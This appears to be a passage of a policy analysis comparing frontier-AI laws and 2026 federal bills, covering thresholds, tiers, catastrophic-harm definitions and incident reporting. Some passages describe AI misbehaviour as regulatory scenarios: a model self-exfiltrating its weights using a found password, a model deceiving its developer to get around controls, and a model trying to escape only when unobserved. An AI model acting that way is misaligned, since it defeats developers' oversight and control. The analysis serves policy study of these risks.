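| Academic research | exempt at any accredited university | exempt at accredited universities in New York, and at the state's Empire AI research consortium |

The old company-size test, in the June text, counted compute spending "in aggregate", with no time limit. Some accounts, including Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, incorrectly call it a test of *annual* spending. A developer that had spent $40 million a year for three years would have met the test. Because a running total never falls, a developer that met it once would have stayed covered. Under the revenue test, a company whose sales collapse drops into the lower tier the next year, even if it still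 has the same models.

The amendments also appear to change who is responsible after a developer sells its model. Suppose B sells all the rights to its model to a large retailer. Under the June text, the retailer would have become the responsible developer. On a plain reading of the amended law, the retailer is not a frontier developer, because it has never trained a frontier model.

Both versions of the RAISE Act apply only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no such limit. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the limit could help the New York law survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts state interference with interstate trade. In practice, the limit exempts few developers, since any chatbot that New Yorkers can use is operating there.

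### What the distillation clause would have done

The distillation clause that the amendments removed was narrower than it first appears, though it covered D despite D's small training runs and so seems to address one of the main weaknesses of a compute threshold.

The biggest limit was the company-size test. D met it only because it had trained several models. A company that distilled one excellent model for $30 million would have made a frontier model but would have had no duties under the law. A company whose distilled models cost just over $5 million each would have needed about twenty of them before the law applied.

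The New York State Senate's June text also counted a model as distilled only if supervised learning gave it capabilities similar to the teacher's. A developer could have argued that its model fell outside this definition because it was clearly weaker than the teacher, or because the teacher had only graded answers during reinforcement learning, which is not supervised learning. The teacher also had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million, so a model distilled from one of D's models would have been exempt.

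The clause would probably have mattered more for the big labs' own smaller models. Suppose A spends $15 million distilling its flagship into a cheaper model, using 10^25 operations. Under the June text, the cheaper model was a frontier model too, so A could not release it without a safety protocol and had to report incidents involving it. Without the clause, the amended law still fully covers A as a company but imposes neither duty for the cheaper model, although far more people may use it than use the flagship.

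### Which developers left, and which might enter

City & State reported that the old compute-cost test would have covered two groups that a revenue test misses: developers with plenty of venture capital but little revenue, and companies in countries such as China, which generally have lower revenue. The first group could exist in principle, and B is an example. But to be covered, a Chinese lab would still have needed a model above 10^26 operations, or one distilled from such a model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which used about 10^25 operations in pre-training, would have been covered only if New York could prove the distillation.

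Other edits widened the law. The most important removed the cost floor, although this will have little effect until computing gets cheaper. Suppose computing falls to half the price B paid, and C then trains its next model with 1.2×10^26 operations for $90 million. The June text would have exempted both that model and C. Under the amended law, C would owe the full set of duties because its revenue is $700 million.

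The lower tier also widens the law a little by covering any developer that has begun training a frontier model, regardless of its revenue or the cost of the training run. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described this as incident reporting "for both big and small models", but the tier covers big and small *developers*, since every frontier model is above the same 10^26 threshold.

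The lower casualty threshold in the amended law's definition of harm could also make a safety framework cover more.

Berman and Oberfield (2025) concluded in the New York Law Journal that the amendments considerably reduced the bill's reach. That is right for developers like B and D, but whether it is right overall depends on the date. In 2026, the amended law almost certainly imposes serious duties on fewer developers than the June text would have. After a few years of falling compute prices, the June text would not have covered some new models above 10^26 that the amended law covers, though the amended law would still not cover cheap distilled models.

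### The release ban and other duties

The June text prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could seek a fine or a court order, so the state could in principle have stopped a release. The amended law contains no such ban, no separate duty to put appropriate safeguards in place and no mention of court orders.

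| Duty or penalty | June 2025 text | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model posing unreasonable risk | banned | no ban |
| Safety plan | publish before deployment, and show the state a nearly complete version on request | publish a more detailed framework, and comply with it |
| Records of safety tests | detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | not required |
| Transparency report for each model | not required | required |
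| Incident reports | within 72 hours | within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Risks from internal use | no separate report | summary to the state, usually every three months |
| Registration | not required | required for large frontier developers, at least every two years |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

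How much of the ban remains depends on what each developer promises. A large frontier developer must explain how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and it must comply with its own framework. Suppose A's framework rules out releasing any model that would help a novice make a biological weapon. If A released one anyway, it could be fined up to $1 million. If the framework had no such rule, A could release the model without breaking the RAISE Act, as long as it published the required information and did not mislead anyone about the risk.

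The case against the ban was reasonable. "Unreasonable risk" is a vague standard for a technology with few settled safety practices, and a developer might have found out what it meant only when the attorney general sued. Courts apply similar standards to other dangerous products, but usually after an accident has shown what went wrong. The case for the ban is that publishing a plan doesn't make a model safe. The ban and the duty to put safeguards in place were the only two provisions that required a developer to limit the risk regardless of its plan, and legislators dropped both.

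Removing the requirement to keep test records also weakens the law, though less obviously. The state could have used those records and a nearly complete safety protocol to ask another laboratory to repeat a developer's tests. It now has to rely mostly on published summaries, although its new oversight office can consider requiring more reporting.

The sponsors did win some provisions that SB 53 lacks. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which starts once a developer has good reason to believe one has occurred, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. New York also requires developers to describe "in detail" how they *handle* risks, while California asks how they *approach* them. City & State counts this wording as a gain, though it seems small. But IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes that developers no longer have to publish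 their safety plans before they release a model.

Registration could be the most useful addition. Outsiders have to guess which companies are in California's upper tier, but in New York an office in the Department of Financial Services must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have registered. Those developers also share the office's running costs. A company that fails to register can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is about 0.004 percent of A's revenue. The list will not show lower-tier companies, and each company initially decides for itself whether it has to register.

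State officials are still setting up the system. In September 2026, Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire and suggested that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The amended law probably does not give the office that power. It allows rules that implement the existing provisions and further requirements to report or publish information, but a kill switch mandate is neither. By mid-November, the office had opened registration and Attorney General Letitia James had announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

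### How the four developers fare in New York

The table assumes that D distilled its models from one of A's and that they come close to matching it.

| Version | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 text | covered | covered | exempt | covered |
| Amended law | all duties | lower tier only | exempt | exempt |

A remains covered, but it no longer faces a release ban, and its maximum fine for a first violation is a tenth of what it was. C is exempt under both versions because it has no model above 10^26 operations and none distilled from such a model. D, which had the same duties as A before the amendments, now has none.

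B is still covered, but its duties are much lighter. Under the June text, it had to follow a safety protocol and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under the amended law, its duties are much the same as in California, and the act's penalty clause again applies only to large frontier developers.

A change to the definition of "deploy" reduces B's duties further. In the June text, the word included a developer's own use of a model, except for training, development and testing. In the amended law, it means making the model available to someone else. So if B uses its model only inside the company, say to write software or run its finances, it does not have to publish a transparency report. A does not have to publish one for a model it uses only internally either, but it must still cover internal use in its framework and its regular summaries to the state, neither of which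 B has to provide.

If a lab like Safe Superintelligence trained a model above 10^26 operations and kept it in-house, New York might hear nothing about the model until the lab reported an incident.

### Illinois: the same coverage with an added audit

Illinois legislators kept the coverage provisions of the California and New York laws and added to the duties. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, has the same 10^26 threshold, $500 million revenue test and definition of catastrophic risk as those laws. It also has New York's 72-hour deadline and registration system.

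Illinois's main addition is an annual independent audit for large frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as a significant new obligation with no counterpart in the other two states. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that New York's earlier drafts included audits and whistleblower protections. Neither appears in the June text, so legislators had dropped them before negotiations with the governor began.

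Audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit that California legislators dropped from SB 53 would have been less public.

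The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the law that covers safety frameworks, transparency reports and honest statements. The law does not require the auditor to test a model, so the phrase "independent inspections of AI systems" in Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* can make the audit sound broader than it is. If A writes a weak framework and follows it, the auditor can honestly report that A complied. The report must also assess A's internal controls in detail, which might usefully reveal that the people responsible for safety have no real authority, but this is still an audit of the company's procedures.

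The audit requirement doesn't affect B, C or D, because B is again in the lower tier, which has no audit, and C and D are exempt. Illinois and California protect B's safety staff from retaliation if they report a serious danger, but New York's act does not.

The text New York legislators chose in June 2025 covered B and D but had no audit. Illinois made the opposite choice, auditing A and leaving B and D where the other states left them.

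A duty in one state can also make up for its absence in another. If A publishes an audit report to comply with Illinois law, people in New York and California can read it too. But this doesn't help when all three states share a gap in coverage. D is exempt in all three because they use the same definition of a frontier model.

This is a drawback of making state laws match. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed New York's amendments because they made rules more consistent across states and gave companies clearer expectations. That helps a company that would otherwise have to apply three different tests to the same model. But if New York had kept its distillation clause, D would have had to write a safety protocol to offer its models there, and people in the other states could have read it.

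## How do definitions of catastrophic harm limit what the duties reach?

Developer A is in the top tier in California, New York and Illinois, but most of its duties there concern *catastrophic risk*. Its safety framework does not have to cover bad medical advice, biased hiring decisions or a scam that costs a family its savings.

### The tests inside "catastrophic risk"

The definition in SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, contains several tests, and a risk has to pass all of them.

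The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the statute sets no minimum probability. If tests suggest a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model will help someone kill 100,000 people, the expected toll is 100 deaths, about twice the statute's threshold for deaths. A developer could still argue that such a small chance is not material.

The harm must also involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. Casualties and property damage count separately, so an attack that kills 50 people and destroys exactly $1 billion of property meets neither test.

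According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, property can be intangible, so stolen trade secrets count, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't. If a cyberattack ruins $400 million of equipment and takes $3 billion off the victim's market value, only the $400 million counts. It is less clear whether lost income counts, such as the revenue a hospital chain loses when it has to close for two weeks.

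The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

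The second item leaves a gap. If criminals direct a cyberattack themselves and use a model to find the weak points and write the code, the model has human oversight. The attack could shut down a power grid and still not fit any of the three pathways.

The developer's work on the model must also "materially contribute" to the harm, and there are three exclusions: lawful activity of the federal government; harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute; and information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source *other than a foundation model*. Because of that wording, a developer cannot use the third exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

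### How the wordings differ

SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE Act used the term *critical harm* instead of *catastrophic risk*. The table compares their definitions with the later ones. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. The entries for it rely on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which found that the draft's definition largely matched those in the state laws. The last column comes from the FRONTIER Act, whose full name is the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

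| Test | SB 1047, as passed | RAISE Act, June 2025 | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously hurt | "mass casualties", with no number | 100 or more | more than 50 | as in SB 53 | more than 50 |
| Money | at least $500 million | at least $1 billion | over $1 billion | as in SB 53 | over $1 billion |
| Single incident | not required | not required | required | not required | required |
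| Causal link | caused or materially enabled | the same, with extra conditions if a person did the harm | materially contributes | as in SB 53 | materially contributes |
| Help with weapons | any that materially enabled the harm | any that materially enabled the harm | expert-level | as in SB 53 | any that is not publicly available, including for cyber weapons |
| Loss of control as a pathway | not listed | not listed | listed | as in SB 53 | listed |
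| Harms outside the list | others of comparable severity | none | none | none | none |

New York legislators broadened the definition of catastrophic harm in some ways and narrowed it in others when they adopted California's wording. They halved the number of casualties required, added loss of control, and dropped the extra causal conditions, but they also added the single-incident test and the requirement that help with a weapon be expert-level.

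SB 1047 was the only one of these texts with an open-ended category. That category could have covered disasters nobody had thought to list, but a developer would have had to guess what counted as comparable.

### Many small frauds

Suppose AI agents built on A's model run scams without supervision and take $3,000 from each of 400,000 people, for a total of $1.2 billion. Theft by false pretense is on California's list, so whether this risk is catastrophic depends on whether the thefts count as a single incident, a term that SB 53 does not define. A court might accept that they do if one agent planned the whole campaign, but it is hard to see how they could if 400 unrelated criminals each set up an agent that steals $3 million.

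The June 2025 RAISE Act and SB 1047 would have covered both versions, as long as the agents acted with little or no human involvement. The Great American AI Act draft would have too, because Obernolte and Trahan left out "single incident". They put the words back in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. The summary of the draft from Trahan's office only lists catastrophic risk as a defined term, so a reader who relied on it could not have told that the draft differed from the state laws on this point.

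There is a reasonable case for the single-incident test. Without it, and with no time limit on adding up losses, any widely used model might eventually qualify as a catastrophic risk. A popular model may have hundreds of millions of users, and if 100 million of them each lose $11, the total passes $1 billion. Cars kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, almost all in separate crashes, but nobody would call each new car model a catastrophic risk.

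But the list of pathways already does some of this filtering. An $11 loss from a chatbot's bad arithmetic is not theft, so it would not count toward the total even without the single-incident test. Dropping the test would mainly bring in crimes that models commit by themselves in large numbers. AI makes that danger worse because one person can run thousands of agents, far more than the number of human con artists one person could supervise.

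The first version of SB 1047, from February 2024, contained a compromise for cyberattacks, counting damage from "a single incident or multiple related incidents". Applied to fraud, that wording would cover the single campaign but not the 400 unrelated criminals, which seems about right for a law on catastrophes.

### Modest help with an attack

Suppose a group with its own trained chemist kills 120 people with a chemical weapon. While preparing the attack, the chemist asked A's model why a reaction kept failing, and the answer saved the group two weeks.

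California's definition probably does not cover advice about one group's failed reaction, because the help must be expert-level and any chemistry graduate might have given the same answer. The FRONTIER Act sets no level of expertise. Its test is whether the assistance was publicly available, and advice this specific is not in any textbook. Both texts also require the help to have contributed materially, and saving two weeks in a yearlong plot may be too little.

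None of these texts defines how much help is material. A model's contribution is plainly material if it raises a plot's chance of success from 10 percent to 60 percent, but lawyers could argue either way about a rise from 10 percent to 12 percent. The February 2024 version of SB 1047 had a more useful test, which was whether the harm would be significantly harder to cause without the model. Evaluators can measure something close to that by giving a task to two groups, only one of which has the model, and comparing their results.

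New York's original causal test was far stricter. When a person carried out the attack, the June 2025 text counted the harm only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the attack was foreseeable as a probable consequence of them, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. Mass murder is almost never a probable consequence of releasing a chatbot, so the test, read literally, could have excluded an attack in which the model's help was decisive. Gluck describes the replacement wording as a broad standard, and for weapons this change may be the most important way the amendments widened the law.

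The FRONTIER Act also narrows the gap for cyberattacks that people direct. Its weapons pathway includes cyber weapons, so the definition could cover a model that wrote new attack code for human hackers, if the attack was large enough.

### A model that escapes and hurts nobody

Suppose developer B is testing a model inside a closed computer system. The model finds a password that someone left in a file and copies its own weights to a rented server. It does nothing more, and nobody is hurt.

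Because B is in California's lower tier, the state would learn of the escape from B only through an incident report. Whether B must file one depends on the definition of a *critical safety incident*, which is separate from the definition of catastrophic risk.

| Event | SB 1047 and June 2025 RAISE Act | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
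| Someone steals or gains unauthorized access to the weights | report if it shows a higher risk of critical harm | report only if it results in death or bodily injury | report | report |
| Developer loses control of the model | report if it shows a higher risk of critical harm | report only if it causes death or bodily injury | report | report |
| Model deceives its developer to get around controls | no separate category | report if it shows materially higher catastrophic risk | no separate category | report if it shows materially higher catastrophic risk |
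| Usual deadline | 72 hours | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | 15 days | 72 hours |

In California and New York, B would have to report the escape only if the model had deceived B in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Using a password that someone left unsecured may not involve deception. Under the FRONTIER Act, B would have to report the loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

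The injury requirement makes least sense for stolen weights. If a foreign government steals a model, any deaths may come years later, and investigators may never trace them to the theft. Reporting is most useful in the first days, when officials might still find the copies or warn likely targets.

The requirement also excludes expensive accidents. If a developer loses control of a model and it does $900 million of damage without hurting anyone, the loss-of-control category does not apply. The category for harm from a catastrophic risk does not apply either, because the damage is under $1 billion. The developer would have to report the incident only if the model had also deceived the developer.

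*Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, welcomes the broader federal wording. The post reads "loss of control" to include any model that breaks out of its testing environment, and suggests that Congress define the term to secure this reading. It also points to aviation, where people who promptly report a near miss usually avoid punishment, so regulators hear about problems before a crash. After an AI-driven intrusion at the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, the public got the victim's account first and the attacker's five days later.

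The post also describes a problem with counting escapes. A developer could have fewer to report because it trained its model not to try to escape, or because the model now tries only when nobody is watching. The reports would look the same in both cases.

Broad categories could also produce many reports of harmless events. Read literally, the FRONTIER Act would require a report if an engineer opened a file of model weights with an expired permission. The June 2025 RAISE Act and SB 1047 handled this better, by requiring a report of a harmless event only if it showed that critical harm had become more likely. B's escaped model would probably have met that condition, but the engineer's access would not.

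### The same definition in different duties

The effect of a high harm threshold depends on the duty attached to it. It matters fairly little for a safety framework. A developer that checks whether its model can help make a biological weapon will run much the same tests whether the law's threshold is 50 casualties or 100, since nobody can predict an attack's toll that precisely. The list of pathways has more effect, because a developer can leave a whole type of harm out of its framework if the list omits it.

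The harm threshold matters more for employees who report dangers. Gluck explains that SB 53 protects safety staff who reasonably believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger *resulting from a catastrophic risk*, or that their employer has broken the law. An employee at A who finds that a model could help someone poison 30 people may not meet the first condition. Other laws might protect that employee, but they would have to work that out before deciding whether to speak up.

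In the FRONTIER Act, the definition also affects what outside reviewers look for. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed organization to assess whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as the point where a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. The reviewer would therefore count all the benefits but only the catastrophic part of the harm. If a model brought $5 billion in benefits, contributed to $6 billion in unrelated frauds and carried a catastrophic risk that the reviewer valued at $1 billion, the reviewer would compare $5 billion with $1 billion and approve.

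The definition of catastrophic harm matters most when it limits the government's power to stop a model, because an official who cannot prove that a danger meets the definition cannot use that power. Developers can still plan for more than the law requires.

### The blocking test in Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model's release or use only if the danger met three conditions: it was foreseeable and imminent; it involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people; and it came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a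 federal court.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to critics that the threshold came directly from California law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement. Cimino is right about the source of the numbers, but SB 53 gives California no power to block a model. Developers there use the definition to decide what to plan for and report. Anthropic made the same definition a condition for stopping a release, where a high threshold limits the law much more.

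TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mocked the threshold for apparently accepting $999 million in damage and 49 deaths. The same criticism applies to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same numbers but is preferred by the draft's critics. The two bills differ more in who decides and when. New York's abandoned release ban is also a useful comparison.

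| | RAISE Act, June 2025 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | 100 or more | more than 50 | more than 50 |
| Standard | "unreasonable risk" | "present or impending" risk | foreseeable and imminent risk |
| Who decides | the developer, then a court if the attorney general sues | the Secretary of Commerce | a federal judge |
| When the block starts | the ban applies before release | when the developer receives the order | when the judge orders it |

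Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The judge would also have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. These rules make a block harder to obtain without changing either number.

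The requirement that the danger be imminent may exclude more than the numbers do. Compare two models:

- The first is almost certain to be used next week in an attack that injures 60 people.
- The second has a 2 percent chance, over the next year, of helping someone release a pathogen that kills 10,000.

The second model's expected toll is 200 deaths, over three times the number of injuries from the first. But the government would struggle to prove that the second danger is imminent, because the attack depends on an unknown person who may not have decided to carry it out yet. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, waiting for evidence of a plot would make the power useless, since people would already have copies by then. It would make more sense to ask whether the *release* is imminent and whether the danger that follows is serious.

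Anthropic proposed a lower standard in June. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block or deter models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". A 2 percent chance of 10,000 deaths could well be significant without being imminent. The framework also included four categories of risk, according to Quartz (2026). The fourth, AI that speeds up AI development, is not among the draft's three reported grounds for blocking models. The draft deals with that risk elsewhere, and Hashim counts this as an improvement on the FRONTIER Act.

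The FRONTIER Act also has an imminence requirement, though "impending" may give officials slightly more discretion. Its early-warning system is weak because, as *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, only licensed reviewers must refer a dangerous model to the Secretary, and they work with roughly five companies. B would have no such reviewer, so the Secretary might not know about its model even if it met every part of the definition.

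There are good reasons to make blocking a model difficult. An order to withdraw a model could ruin a company, and an administration could threaten such an order to punish a critic. Cimino argued that the power needs safeguards against abuse and that a court should apply a meaningful standard, as courts do when they act on urgent workplace or chemical dangers.

The comparison with US workplace safety law does not help the draft much, because under that law the danger of a single death or serious injury can be enough for a court to intervene. Mowshowitz adds that the government can get a temporary order under that law without first notifying the employer, and argues that mistakes with frontier AI could be far harder to undo. He takes the danger of abuse seriously but would let the government block a model first and have the developer challenge the order quickly in court.

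The FRONTIER Act comes close to that arrangement. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and the government must make a new finding to renew it. The developer gets a fast hearing where the government must prove its case. These rules seem to protect against abuse better than a very high bar would, because they limit how long a wrong decision lasts while still letting officials act on a danger they cannot yet fully prove.

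Anthropic said it would revise the draft's provisions on state law, and Cimino added that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Lowering the casualty threshold alone would do little, since a danger to 30 people can be just as hard to prove imminent as a danger to 60. Going back to the June standard of "significant risk" would let the government act on more of the dangers the bill is meant to address.

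## Where do the federal proposals of 2026 draw their lines?

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but several proposals from 2026 show whom such a law might cover. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, and Anthropic published its policy framework. On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a reworked version of the draft's frontier-model provisions. Anthropic also turned its framework into bill text, which leaked in October.

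### The thresholds side by side

The table's figures for the June draft come from the Future of Privacy Forum and from the Canary Institute's section-by-section review, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. The figures for the July bill come from its text, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the leaked draft, whose pages carry a last-edited date of September 29.

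| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | over 10^26 | over 10^26 | over 10^25 | over 10^25 |
| Money test for any coverage | over $50 million in revenue in the previous year | none | over $500 million a year in AI revenue, *or* over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | none |
| Money test for heavier duties | over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | over $50 million in revenue *and* at least $1 billion in AI spending | no second tier | $500 million in revenue |
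| Money test for the top tier | no third tier | over $5 billion in revenue *and* at least $10 billion in AI spending | no third tier | no third tier |

The FRONTIER Act's dollar thresholds are totals over 36 months, so they are lower than they first look. Its $50 million revenue test averages about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's $500 million. The top tier's thresholds average about $1.7 billion a year in revenue and $3.3 billion in AI spending.

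### A lab with no revenue

The June draft would have exempted developer B completely. B has trained a model with 2×10^26 operations, but its revenue is $5 million, and the draft required $50 million for any coverage. In its post, the Canary Institute names Safe Superintelligence as a real lab that could have trained a model above 10^26 operations under the draft without having to tell anyone. The institute also suggests that the draft's lower tier was nearly empty, because almost every frontier developer either earned over $500 million or fell outside the draft.

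B would also have lost its state duties, because for three years the draft would have stopped states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expected this to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. B currently has to report critical safety incidents to California. Under the draft, it would not have had to report them to either the state or the federal government. B's employees would have gained whistleblower protections, which the draft extended to the whole industry.

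Obernolte and Trahan removed the revenue floor in July. Under the FRONTIER Act, B is a frontier developer as soon as it begins training a model using more than 10^26 operations. It must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and publish a transparency report for each new frontier model it deploys. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, that report covers the model's capabilities and risk assessments, which California does not require of B. But the bill leaves out the draft's whistleblower protections.

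The change may reveal very little about Safe Superintelligence's work, although *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes it and expects it to show what the lab has been doing. As in New York, a developer does not have to produce a transparency report for a model it uses only in-house. The public registry and the reports on the risks of internal use both start at the large tier, so officials might not know that the lab had trained a frontier model.

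### The large tier changed in both directions

The FRONTIER Act's large tier can cover a fast-growing company much sooner than the state laws do. Suppose again that B launches a product in January 2027 and earns $200 million a month. B would become a large frontier developer under California's law in January 2028, but it would join the FRONTIER Act's large tier on February 1, 2027, because that act checks a developer's size on the first day of each month. If the act had already been in force for a year, B would have to publish a safety framework 90 days later, in early May.

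The new test also moves some companies down to the base tier. For example, a company might have $700 million in annual revenue and have trained a model above 10^26 operations, but spend only $300 million a year on AI. The June draft would have classed it as large. Under the July bill, its 36-month spending of $900 million puts it in the base tier, which requires neither a framework nor an audit. Few frontier developers are likely to spend so little today, but more could as training gets cheaper.

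It is hard to see what the revenue half of the large-tier test is for. It exempts only frontier developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years but had total sales of no more than $50 million. B fits that description, but an ordinary startup wouldn't need the exemption because it would fall below the spending threshold anyway.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, finds the same problem in the top tier. A research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it made its first sale. He would replace "and" with "or", so that meeting either test would be enough. This would cover the research venture, but also a bank with $5 billion in revenue that had trained one frontier model on a modest budget. Keeping only the spending test would cover the venture without covering the bank.

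The bill's definition of an affiliate may also have a gap. It covers companies that control each other, or share an owner, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. This is probably a drafting error, and California's definition has no such limit. But a company that earned its revenue in one subsidiary and did its AI research in another could try to exploit the gap.

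### Who checks whether a safety plan is good enough

Coverage widened at the bottom, but Obernolte and Trahan moved one of the strongest duties up to the new top tier. The June draft required every large frontier developer to hire a licensed *independent verification organization*, or IVO, every six months. The IVO had to determine whether the developer was complying with the law, including its own safety framework, and whether its measures were adequate to control catastrophic risk.

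The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to have an annual audit of whether they follow their framework, and the auditor does not need a license. Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it, so very large developers need this audit too. Only very large developers also need an IVO to judge whether their risk controls are adequate.

Suppose B's sales grow to $600 million a year while its AI spending stays at $1.5 billion. Under the June draft, a licensed reviewer would have assessed twice a year whether B's risk controls were adequate. The July bill counts spending over 36 months, which for B is $4.5 billion, less than half of what the top tier requires. An auditor would instead check once a year whether B was following its own framework. If the framework had no plan for a model that could help with a biological weapon, the auditor could still find B in compliance.

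There are reasonable arguments for this change. Judging a company's safety measures takes far more expertise than checking compliance, and few organizations can do it well. King thinks the tiers sensibly match the scrutiny to the risk. Under the bill, the Commerce Department must also set minimum requirements for the frameworks of all large developers, so a completely empty framework should not pass. How much this protects the public depends on how demanding those requirements are, since they would have to work for companies the department had never examined closely.

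Still, the new top tier is defined by revenue and spending, which makes sense only if risk rises with them. A developer of B's size can train a model with well over 10^26 operations, and the bill does not tie the adequacy review to what a model can do.

### Which real companies fall in each tier

*Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that the FRONTIER Act's top tier includes roughly five companies but does not name them. The placements below are inferences from public evidence about compute and company size.

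| FRONTIER Act tier | Likely companies | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; probably xAI; possibly Microsoft and Meta | for Microsoft and Meta, whether they have trained a model above 10^26; for xAI, its revenue including affiliates |
| Large | none clearly identified | some private labs publish neither their spending nor their compute |
| Base | possibly Safe Superintelligence | whether it has trained a model above 10^26, and whether it now has revenue |
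| Not covered | probably DeepSeek and Moonshot | whether either has trained a much larger model than those with public estimates |

If these guesses are right, the change has removed few or no companies from the adequacy review so far. Most companies in the top tier would also have counted as large under the June draft. The change matters more for the next lab to reach the frontier, which could spend years in the large tier before it enters the top one.

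Anthropic's framework would cover more companies. Meta clearly qualifies, since training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8×10^25 operations and Meta spends far more than $1 billion a year on AI research. DeepSeek is close to the compute threshold, since V4-Pro's pre-training used just under 10^25 operations and later training could take the total past that. To be covered, DeepSeek would also have to meet the revenue or spending test, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it does.

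A recent disclosure from Anthropic makes the choice between 10^25 and 10^26 more important. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 operations, including post-training, and often considerably less. A commenter says the statement covers most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and infers that the larger Mythos and Fable models probably used more.

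If any of those larger models passed 10^26, Anthropic is a frontier developer under the state laws and would be one under the FRONTIER Act. But the Claude models at or below 10^26 are not frontier models under any of these texts. Anthropic would not have to publish transparency reports for them or cover them in its framework, and the Secretary of Commerce could not suspend them in an emergency. Anthropic's own proposal would cover those that used more than 10^25.

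### How the four developers fare

As before, the table assumes that all of C's revenue comes from AI. For the leaked draft, it also assumes that revenue is the only way into the heavier tier.

| Text | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | large tier | exempt | exempt | exempt |
| FRONTIER Act | very large tier | base tier | exempt | exempt |
| Anthropic's framework | covered | covered | covered | exempt |
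| Anthropic's leaked draft | heavier tier | base tier | heavier tier | exempt |

B fares best under the June draft and has the most to do under Anthropic's framework, which has one set of duties for every covered developer. Like A, B would have to publish a risk report every six months and have an independent evaluator review it.

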